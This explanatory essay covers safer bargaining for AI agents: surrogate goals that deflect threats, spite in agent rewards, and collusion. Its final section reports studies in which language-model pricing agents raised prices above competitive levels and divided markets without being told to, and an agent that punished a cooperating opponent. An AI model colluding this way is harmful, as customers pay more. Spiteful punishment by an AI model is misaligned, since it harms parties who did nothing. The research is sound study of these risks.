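A surrogate goal is a safe improvement that protects one agent against threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann published the first article about it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

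*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

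If the advertisements would do $500 of damage, the agent refuses 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threats, the switch saves Bob an average of $300 per threat. A surrogate goal doesn't make his agent any harder to coerce, so Bob still has to leave the market in the other 40% of cases, and Alice has no reason to object.

For this to work, the agent must respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a real one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do that in 101 scenarios. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

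1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Further training, or fine-tuning, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
3. A program divided the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version.
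4. The program used the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate requests matter because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if it has information that the threat is harmless. In the third and fourth methods, the model that makes the decision receives no information that the threat was unusual.

Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, to check whether the methods had changed how the models responded to burning money in general. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' behavior by about 1% to 5%, fine-tuning by about 9%, and the simple prompt by slightly more than 5% if the model reasoned first and over 10% if it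 didn't. Overall, the three-step method was best.

The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are very old. In early trials, some never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write detailed instructions to get more varied and sensible behavior before they could test anything. A surrogate goal can't fix the more basic problem of a model giving in to a trivial threat, such as by surrendering a business to avoid some pizzas.

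The scenarios also had no real Alice choosing between the threats. If both threats cost her the same and work equally well, she has no reason to choose the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the real one. But Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that the two sides may not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. If Alice owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for $60, she will prefer that threat to burning $100, and Bob may not know about the newspaper when he sets the surrogate goal. Alice must also believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal, which will be hard to prove unless she can inspect the agent.

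It is too early to expect models to arrange all this for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk has the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they do help with some parts of the research. The Center plans to test whether models make rigid commitments without considering such improvements.

### Keeping spite out of agents

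An agent may also refuse a settlement because it wants the other side to do badly. We can model spite by subtracting s times the other side's result from the agent's own. In Fearon's original example, where both sides would lose $20 in a fight, fighting is worth $30 to each, or 30 − 30s to a spiteful side. A settlement that gives it x dollars is worth x − s(100 − x). It should accept when

x ≥ (30 + 70s) / (1 + s)

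If both sides are equally spiteful, the bargaining range shrinks as follows:

| Spite (s) | Least that each side will accept | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | $40 |
| 0.25 | $38 | $24 |
| 0.5 | $43.33 | $13.33 |
| 1 | $50 | $0 |

When s = 1, the agents care only about the gap between their payoffs, so the game is zero-sum. A safe improvement is then also useless to them, because changing the payoffs from −3 each to 1 each leaves the gap at zero.

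Developers can create a spiteful agent without meaning to. Rewarding an agent for beating its opponent by as much as possible is the case s = 1, and many games and tournaments score agents that way. Such a reward would have favored Facebook's most stubborn negotiator, which outscored its human partners but earned no more points than the earlier version. The simplest precaution is to reward agents for their own results.

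Punishment is harder to handle, because some readiness to punish protects an agent from exploitation. Stastny and colleagues adapted a method in which agents respond to cheating by acting selfishly, and deliberately had their agents minimize the cheater's reward instead. The punishment was temporary, but an agent that mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating used it on an opponent that was trying to cooperate. A test for spite should therefore remove every strategic reason to punish. For example, in a final, anonymous round, researchers could let an agent pay to reduce the winnings of a stranger that has done nothing to it. An agent that pays probably values the harm itself.

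### When agents get along at others' expense

All the proposals so far take into account only the parties to the dispute. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another. In collusion, agents cooperate when other people need them to compete. One of their case studies of collusion is pricing software in the German retail gasoline market.

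A made-up market shows who gains and who loses. Two shops buy a product for $10 a unit and together sell 160 − 5p units a day at a price of p dollars. The cheaper shop gets all the customers, and the shops split them if their prices are equal.

| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $12 | $100 | $100 | 100 |
| Both charge $16 | $240 | $240 | 80 |
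| First charges $15, second $16 | $425 | $0 | 85 |

Raising both prices from $12 to $16 earns the shops another $280 a day. Customers who still buy pay $320 more, and those who stop buying lose benefits worth another $40. The settlement between the shops is stable and peaceful, but customers lose $80 a day more than the shops gain.

Each shop could earn more today by cutting its price to $15, so the settlement depends on what happens next. Suppose a cut would send both prices back to $12 for good, and let δ be the chance that the market continues for another day. Keeping the price at $16 pays when

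240 / (1 − δ) ≥ 425 + 100δ / (1 − δ)

or when δ is at least about 0.57. This is the same calculation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that is patient, reliable and wary of starting fights will keep the price high.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude, and similar results appeared in auctions. Concern about price wars was one cause. Seemingly harmless differences in prompt wording strongly affected how high prices went, so a company could encourage collusion without meaning to.

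Researchers had already studied collusion among simpler programs that learn to set prices by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those programs are limited in practice because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model can start setting prices from written instructions alone, which makes it a more plausible source of collusion in real markets.

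Firms can also collude by dividing up a market, which lets them avoid competing even if they never discuss a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models did this when they ran firms that sold several products and decided how much of each to supply. These studies are all simulations, so they don't show how much language models already affect what real customers pay.

Measures that reduce conflict between agents can make collusion worse. A price war costs both shops money, so an agreement to replace it with something harmless to both would count as a safe Pareto improvement, even though customers would lose the low prices. Verifiable commitments have the same drawback. If the two shops' agents could inspect each other's code and confirm that neither would ever undercut the other, the $16 price would hold even if δ were far below 0.57.
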